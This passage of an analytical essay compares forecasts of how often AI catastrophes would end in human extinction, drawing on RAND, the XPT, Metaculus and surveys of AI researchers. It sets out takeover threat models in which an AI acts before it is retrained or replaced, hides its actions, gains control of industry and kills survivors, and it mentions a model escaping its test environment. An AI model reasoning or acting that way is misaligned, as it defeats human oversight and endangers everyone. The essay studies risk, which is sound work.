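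But waiting may be too risky for an AI, because its developers could retrain or replace it, or a rival AI could get ahead of it. It could also misjudge its chances. One XPT team pointed out that an AI would need control of chip production, mining and robot manufacturing, and that people would try to stop it while it was acquiring them. The team also listed the armed forces it would face, including American forces spread around the world and under the sea.

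AI could cause extinction without being hostile. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to whether people survive. Some XPT participants gave similar examples, such as an AI that removes oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. Such a system wouldn't have to search for survivors, since a change to the whole atmosphere would reach remote areas as well as cities. But these examples assume an AI with power over the entire planet that nobody manages to stop during what would probably be a slow process.

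### RAND's 2025 study

A RAND team tried to test whether an AI could cause human extinction. Its hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". The researchers assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone and considered only whether it could succeed. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as possible means, and counted only the death of the whole species as success.

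| Route | RAND's finding | What would happen to the last survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably can't cause extinction | Some would live outside the worst-hit areas |
| Pathogens | A plausible extinction threat | The AI would have to reach isolated communities |
| Ordinary climate change | Can't cause extinction | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Could make the Earth uninhabitable | No refuge would remain |

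The last row concerns gases that industry can already make, which warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a smaller mass of these gases than of the plastic people make each year would be enough to cause extinction. The AI would have to arrange the production and evade international monitoring, but it would not have to find people in order to kill them.

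The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, and persuade people to help it while hiding its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because it would need to attack again after society began to collapse. According to the team, an AI missing any of the four would fail, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

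*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of attack, and that people can't predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. One commenter answered that the group should then describe a strategy that RAND had missed. Both have a point, because examining three kinds of attack can't rule out a fourth, but the mere possibility of a fourth isn't evidence that one exists.

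The group also objects that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone to take power. The Netherlands, with about nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. If an AI took control in a similar way, with few deaths, it could then kill everyone by any means and at any speed it liked. Isolation would protect survivors much less in that case, because nobody could organise resistance and the AI would be in no hurry to find them.

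This objection weakens RAND's conclusion about what an AI could do, but its effect on the extinction share is less clear. The Existential Risk Observatory says an AI in control would have billions of years to act. The forecasts, however, stop at 2100, and an AI that ruled without killing many people by then would not have caused a catastrophe in the sense used here. An AI in control would also have less reason to kill people, since they could no longer threaten it.

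RAND's study doesn't give an extinction share because the team was sceptical of numerical forecasts. But its results suggest that the share should be much lower for an AI that relied only on nuclear weapons than for one that could pursue isolated communities or change the climate.

### Why an AI might leave people alive

XPT participants who gave low forecasts most often argued that killing everyone is extremely difficult. An AI would have to track down people on small islands, in jungle villages and in deserts, and one team noted that two million people live in the Sahara alone. They also saw no reason for an AI to kill these people, who wouldn't threaten it and would have few resources it wanted.

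This argument is strong for an AI that kills people only when they get in its way. It is weaker if the AI expects survivors to rebuild and become a threat, since killing a few thousand people might then be an easy way to prevent that. It also fails for an AI that changes the whole environment. The difficulty of finding people also depends on the technology. Tracking down remote villages would be a huge project for a present-day army, but perhaps a minor one for a system that already controlled most of the world's industry.

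An AI might also need the people it kills to keep it running. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opposing views of AI risk, includes one speaker's argument that powerful AI will arrive before AI that can maintain itself. Such a system would need people to run power stations and replace broken parts, so if civilisation collapsed, it would stop working and some humans would outlive it. This matches RAND's fourth requirement.

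A careful AI would presumably wait until robots could do this work, so AI's need for human help protects people mainly from an early or careless attack. The extinction share may therefore depend on the forecast date. If the XPT superforecasters expected AI to need human help for decades, their much lower extinction shares for AI by 2030 and 2050 would make sense.

AI can do harm on a small scale, but such incidents don't lower the extinction share. A failed attack lowers the share only if it kills at least a tenth of humanity and leaves survivors. Early failures could prevent later catastrophes if they led people to improve their defences.

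Misuse probably does more to lower AI's share. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish autonomous misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, from organisational failure, competitive deployment and harmful use by people. A government that uses AI to fight a larger war usually wants its own citizens to live. If an AI-assisted war or pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, the survivors' prospects depend mainly on the weapons used and on whether the attacker wants to continue. The extinction share should then be close to that of an ordinary nuclear war or engineered pandemic, although a forecaster may count the event under AI.

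The overall extinction share for AI is an average of the shares for each type of AI catastrophe, weighted by how common each type is. The following numbers are again invented.

| Type of AI catastrophe | Fraction of AI catastrophes | Extinction share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to kill others | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Accidents and failures of systems that people depend on | 20% | 5% | 1% |
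| A hostile AI acts on its own | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| All types | 100% | | 18.2% |

The total is almost the same as the superforecasters' 18%, although this forecaster thinks a hostile AI that causes a catastrophe would usually kill everyone. Another forecaster could reach the same total by expecting most AI catastrophes to involve hostile systems that usually leave survivors. If the first forecaster moved nine percentage points from misuse to hostile AI, the total would rise to 25%, the same as the AI experts' share, without the forecaster changing their view of what would happen to survivors in any type of catastrophe.

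## What a high extinction share shows about AI

In 2020 a LessWrong commenter suggested that AI may be the risk most likely to wipe out humanity relative to its chance of causing "major carnage". Even if that is right, AI isn't necessarily more likely than nuclear war to end humanity, because it might be much less likely to cause a catastrophe at all.

### The ratio of two extinction risks

For each cause, E equals C multiplied by the extinction share. Dividing the equation for AI by the one for nuclear war gives

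E_AI / E_nuclear = (C_AI / C_nuclear) × (AI's extinction share / nuclear war's extinction share)

The XPT superforecasters' medians for C were 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear war, and the extinction shares were 17.8% and 1.85%. The ratio is therefore

0.53 × 9.6 = 5.1

On these figures, AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe but more likely to cause extinction, entirely because a larger share of AI catastrophes end in extinction. Other forecasts also rank AI first, but not always for that reason. The Metaculus rows below use near-extinction instead of extinction.

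| Forecasters | AI compared with | Ratio of C | Ratio of shares | Ratio of extinction risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Nuclear war | 0.53 | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| XPT specialists | Nuclear war | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Metaculus, latest values | Nuclear war | 1.1 | 6 | 6.8 |
| XPT superforecasters | Engineered pathogens | 2.7 | 14 | 38 |
| XPT specialists | Engineered pathogens | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
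| Metaculus, latest values | Engineered organisms | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The superforecasters and the specialists both consider AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But the specialists also consider an AI catastrophe more likely than a nuclear one, so their ranking depends less on the extinction share. They also consider AI more likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction, although AI's extinction share is lower.

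### Removing AI's high share

If every kind of catastrophe were equally likely to end in extinction, the common share would be 11%, because the superforecasters gave 1% to extinction from all causes and 9.05% to catastrophe. Extinction would then have a probability of 0.24% from AI and 0.44% from nuclear war, which reverses the ranking. A common share of 2% or 50% would also reverse it, because a common share cancels out of the formula and leaves only the ratio of the two catastrophe probabilities.

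If AI's share fell to nuclear war's 1.85% and nothing else changed, AI's extinction risk would fall from 0.38% to about 0.04%, roughly half that of nuclear war. The two risks would be equal if AI's share were 3.5% (0.074 / 2.13). The sixteen superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers had an AI share of 4.8%, not far above that level, although their share for nuclear war may also have been lower.

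The specialists' ranking stays the same under both changes. Their common share of 30% (6% / 20%) gives an extinction risk of 3.6% for AI and 2.4% for nuclear war. The nuclear experts' share of 6.9% gives 0.83% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war. Someone who accepts the specialists' values of C could therefore reject every argument that AI catastrophes are unusually lethal and still rank AI above nuclear war.

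### A high share with a low probability

A threat can have a high extinction share and still be very unlikely to cause extinction. A physics experiment that would destroy the planet if it went wrong has an extinction share of 100%, even if the chance of an accident is one in a trillion. Likewise, a forecaster who thinks a hostile AI would kill everyone can give AI a very high share but a negligible extinction risk, if they also think nobody will build such a system this century.

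Recent forecasts show how much C alone can change the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that would kill more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article gives the medians.

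| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 (XPT) | Superforecasters, 2026 | AI experts, 2022 (XPT) | AI experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% |

If the 2022 extinction shares still held, the new medians for 2100 would imply an extinction risk of 0.43% for superforecasters and 1.25% for experts. Even with the share unchanged, the experts' figure would be less than half the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave. The panels had different members and the wording may have differed, so the fall does not show that AI experts in general have become less worried.

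The superforecasters' median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose tenfold to 0.1%, even though the deadline was four years away instead of eight. Even if half of such catastrophes led to extinction by 2030, this median would imply an extinction risk of only 0.05%.

### Where the line for a catastrophe falls

The size of AI's lead in extinction share also depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. In the 2008 conference survey, the same participants gave forecasts for more than one threshold, so the survey can show the threshold's effect with the forecasters held constant. The table compares AI with nuclear war.

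| Threshold for a catastrophe | Ratio of C | Ratio of shares | Ratio of extinction risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million dead | 0.33 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 billion dead | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone dead | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Changing the catastrophe threshold changes how much of the difference between AI and nuclear war comes from C and how much from the extinction share, but the ratio of their extinction risks stays at 5. At the highest threshold, every share is 100% by definition, so the whole difference is in C. A statement such as "AI's extinction share is ten times that of nuclear war" therefore means little unless the threshold is given.

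Some recent studies set the threshold for catastrophe far below a tenth of humanity. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks for 2025 to 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. According to MIT Sloan, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome if current trends continue.

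A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. The XPT's AI experts gave about a 0.02% chance of extinction from AI by 2030. Dividing that by 10% gives a share of 0.2%, whereas dividing it by the experts' own 0.35% probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity gives 5.7%. The shares differ because the denominators differ, so the higher share doesn't mean that anyone thinks AI is more lethal.

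The extinction share depends heavily on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Samotsvety's forecasters gave an aggregate 9.7% chance that AI would directly kill at least a million people within ten years. One of them cited a 5% Metaculus forecast for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, with half of that risk falling by 2035, which implies 2.5% by then. Different people made the two forecasts, but together they suggest that lowering the threshold from a tenth of humanity to even a million deaths would cut the extinction share to about a quarter of its size.

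### Which events count as AI catastrophes

A definition can also raise the extinction share by leaving out events that people usually survive. Suppose a forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance. As in the invented example above, a hostile AI causes a fifth of these catastrophes and kills everyone in 80% of those cases. Misuse and accidents cause the rest and seldom lead to extinction.

| Definition of "AI catastrophe" | C | E | Extinction share |
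|---|---|---|---|
| Any in which AI plays a major part | 2% | 0.36% | 18% |
| Only those in which an AI seizes power | 0.4% | 0.32% | 80% |

The narrower definition more than quadruples the share, although it covers slightly less extinction risk. Someone who always means AI takeover by "AI catastrophe" will therefore find it obvious that most such catastrophes would end in extinction. The same person may count every nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, including the many that don't threaten the species. A fair comparison would set AI takeover against the worst kind of nuclear war, or all AI catastrophes against all nuclear ones.

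Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey mentioned a rogue AI, but also engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and a nuclear conflict that AI escalates. According to Insider.gr, one of the less worried participants thought the most plausible routes to deaths on this scale would involve human decisions, with AI perhaps in a supporting role. The more a group of forecasters has these other cases in mind, rather than a takeover, the closer AI's share should be to the shares of the weapons involved.

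New evidence about smaller dangers can move the extinction share in a misleading direction. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose that, before the incident, someone gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.4% chance of causing extinction. The incident persuades them that AI systems will often escape control and do great damage before people stop them, so they raise those chances to 4% and 0.5%. Their extinction share drops from 20% to 12.5%, even though they now think extinction is more likely.

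The share can also rise when safety work succeeds. If better safeguards prevented many cases of misuse but did little about hostile AI, C might fall from 2% to 1.2% and E from 0.4% to 0.38%. The share would then rise from 20% to 32%, even though both risks had fallen. A change in the share is therefore uninformative unless we also know how C changed. The recent fall in AI's near-extinction share on Metaculus was informative because C changed only slightly.

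### From extinction to existential catastrophe

Extinction is only one way to lose humanity's potential permanently. Write X for the probability that a cause produces an existential catastrophe, and divide it into three parts:

X = E + U + L

Here U is the probability of a mass-death catastrophe that leaves survivors but permanently destroys their prospects, and L is the probability that humanity's prospects are destroyed without mass deaths. Dividing by C gives

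X/C = extinction share + U/C + L/C

The first two terms cannot add up to more than 100%, because E and U cover only events that are also catastrophes, but the last term has no such limit. The following numbers are invented.

| Cause | C | E | U | L | X | X/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 6% | 7.5% | 150% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |

For AI, X/C is 150%, so it cannot be a share of catastrophes. The ratio can exceed 100% because an AI could take permanent control while nearly everyone stays alive, an outcome this forecaster thinks more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. Nuclear war and pandemics mainly add U, the chance that survivors never rebuild, since it is hard to see how either could permanently ruin humanity's prospects without first killing a great many people.

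Isolation, differing susceptibility and falling transmission, the three reasons to expect survivors discussed in the previous section, can lower E without lowering U much. A few thousand people in the Sahara would keep humanity from extinction even if they never rebuilt a civilisation. With AI, the remoteness of such groups does not affect L.

### Ord's estimates by cause

Toby Ord estimated existential catastrophe separately for each cause. According to Aird's database, he warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective, since he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. The table lists his estimates beside the XPT's medians for extinction.

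| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | XPT superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | XPT specialists, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | About 17% | 1% | 6% |

Ord put the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, whereas both XPT groups put it at about five times. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that Ord and the superforecasters differed even more in how they compared nuclear war with engineered pathogens. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was 7.4 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at a thirtieth of that from engineered pandemics.

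Ord's estimates cover a broader outcome and have a later deadline, which might explain some of this. His AI estimate is 26 times the superforecasters' figure. If the broader outcome explained the whole gap, 96% of the existential risk from AI would come from futures in which people survive. Someone who fears a permanent loss of control more than extinction could believe that. But Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 300 times the superforecasters' figure, and by the same explanation nearly all of that risk would have to come from civilisations that collapse and never recover. It is more plausible that Ord thought such pandemics far more dangerous than the superforecasters did, and the same may be true of AI.

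The specialists are closer to Ord on two of the three causes. His figures for AI and engineered pandemics are each about three times theirs, and the broader outcome he forecasts could more easily explain gaps of that size. It can't explain the difference on nuclear war, where their figure is higher than his.

Other estimates in Aird's database use definitions broader than extinction but narrower than Ord's. Pamlin and Armstrong estimated a 0 to 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a collapse without recovery within a hundred years. Their definition does not clearly include a world under permanent AI control with a functioning economy. In response to Ord, James Fodor estimated the existential risk from AI over the next century at 0.05%, but he considered only one way it could happen.

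### The follow-up study on AI disagreement

In April and May 2023, after the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven "sceptical" participants, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" domain experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The participants forecast other outcomes as well as extinction.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
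|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of output or population, which is narrower than Ord's outcome. If an AI permanently took all power from people, but a few million of them survived in a world with a productive economy, this would not count. The forecasts therefore cover E plus the parts of U and L that involve a collapse.

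The groups were much closer on the last question than on existential catastrophe by 2100. That last question covered extinction caused by AI, whether intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse; a halving of the human population because of AI that pursues the wrong aims; and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. A peaceful loss of control that left people content would not count here either.

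The sceptics' figure is 250 times higher on this question than on the existential question, but the two questions differ in both outcome and deadline. A constant annual risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would come to about 2.7% by 2100. On that assumption, the longer period accounts for a factor of about 11 and the broader outcome for about 23. The sceptics probably expected less of the risk to fall in this century than a constant rate implies, since they didn't expect AI to displace humans until 2450. In that case, the longer period accounts for more of the difference and the broader outcome for less.

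Part of the participants' remaining disagreement was about whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI, which directly affects the extinction share. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a reader who broadly shared the concerned group's views put extinction at perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI, and therefore found the report's focus on extinction confusing. At that ratio, a 20% probability of such outcomes implies a 4% probability of extinction, close to the 3% given by the XPT's AI experts.

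### What AI researchers were asked

The largest surveys of AI researchers combine extinction with disempowerment in a single question. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run them since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main wording, in which researchers give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," with no deadline.

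*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers took part. The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

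The researchers disagreed widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. AI Impacts had emailed 19,874 people who published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after excluding people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

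Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 survey's question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the results by citing four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes. Three had a median of 5% and one had 10%, and each respondent answered two of them. The similar medians are some evidence that no single phrase produced the result, but they don't show how much of the probability is for extinction, because a researcher who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9% enters the same 10% as one who reverses those figures.

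For that reason, nobody can calculate an extinction share from these surveys, which give neither E on its own nor a value for C to go with the combined question. If anything, they estimate part of X. A median of 10% with no deadline is compatible with the XPT AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100.

Small changes to the question and the audience can greatly change the answers. Organisers of a public event at Harvard University adapted the AI Impacts question by adding a note about "unimpeded" development. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be more worried than most, so the note was probably not the main reason for the high median. It could still have raised the answers, because respondents had to ignore regulation and other attempts to slow AI down.

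### What "p(doom)" meant in 2026

In everyday discussion, people often don't specify which outcome they mean. People who work on AI use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes some kind of doomsday. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

The term reached a much wider public in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports the response of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and an earlier estimate by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind,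 and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |

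Amodei's 25% may not be more pessimistic than Hubinger's 10%, because Amodei's outcome is vaguer and probably broader, and he set no deadline. Marcus Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown, so we can't infer much about the overall risk from it without the probability of that condition. It contributes 35 percentage points to the total if the condition has a 50% chance of holding, but only 7 if the chance is 10%.

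One can still compare some of these figures with the surveys, because extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate implies at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by about 2036, while the median AI expert in the 2026 survey gave a 2% chance by 2050. Hubinger's probability of catastrophe is therefore at least five times as high, whatever share of catastrophes either of them expects to end in extinction.

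Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, has said that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The XPT superforecasters agreed with him if he meant that extinction from AI (0.38%) is less likely than a nuclear catastrophe (4%), but they thought extinction from AI was more likely than extinction from nuclear war.

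Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, has used several measures of AI risk. In 2019 he guessed that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and called the number made up. That loss could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes his more recent concern about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He wrote that most people could die if that happened, which would be a catastrophe but not necessarily extinction.

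Some pollsters don't ask for a probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That figure is the share of researchers who gave this answer, not an estimate of the risk, since a person can find a danger very plausible and still think it unlikely.

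### Setting priorities

Someone deciding where to spend money to prevent extinction needs E, not the extinction share. They also need to know how much the money would achieve. If the next million dollars would remove a fraction r of a cause's extinction risk, the benefit is

E × r

With the superforecasters' figures, spending on AI reduces extinction risk more than the same spending on nuclear war if r for AI is more than about a fifth of r for nuclear war. r is higher for problems that are easier to make progress on. It is often higher for neglected problems too, because the first people to work on a problem can take the easiest opportunities.

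The XPT's participants seem to have taken this into account. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. In a survey after the tournament, participants divided $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, and the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. They may have considered nuclear war the bigger problem overall but thought AI more neglected.

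The ranking also depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors. With a population of eight billion, the superforecasters' extinction probabilities imply 30 million expected deaths from AI and 6 million from nuclear war. But they thought nuclear war was more than twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe with survivors (3.9% versus 1.75%). The next table adds the expected deaths from these catastrophes.

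| Deaths in each catastrophe with survivors | Expected deaths, AI | Expected deaths, nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 44 million | 37 million |
| 2 billion | 65 million | 84 million |

If such catastrophes kill two billion people on average, nuclear war has the higher expected death toll. Someone who counts only these deaths should worry more about nuclear war, despite AI's much higher extinction share, but someone who also gives great weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent should worry more about AI.

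There is less evidence about how easily AI risk can be reduced than about how large it is. In the 2026 survey, forecasters with high and low estimates agreed that slower AI progress would reduce the danger by giving society time to adapt. Their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. That suggests a large benefit from slowing down, but it doesn't show that any particular policy would slow progress or what slowing it would cost.

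For some decisions the exact ratio hardly matters. One sceptic in the follow-up study thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response, because both are far too high. The ratio matters more when people must choose between kinds of protection with limited money. Food reserves and refuges can help survivors of a nuclear war or pandemic, and so reduce E and U. They would not help against an AI that took permanent control without killing anyone, so a person who thinks L is the largest part of the risk from AI has to concentrate on preventing the loss of control.
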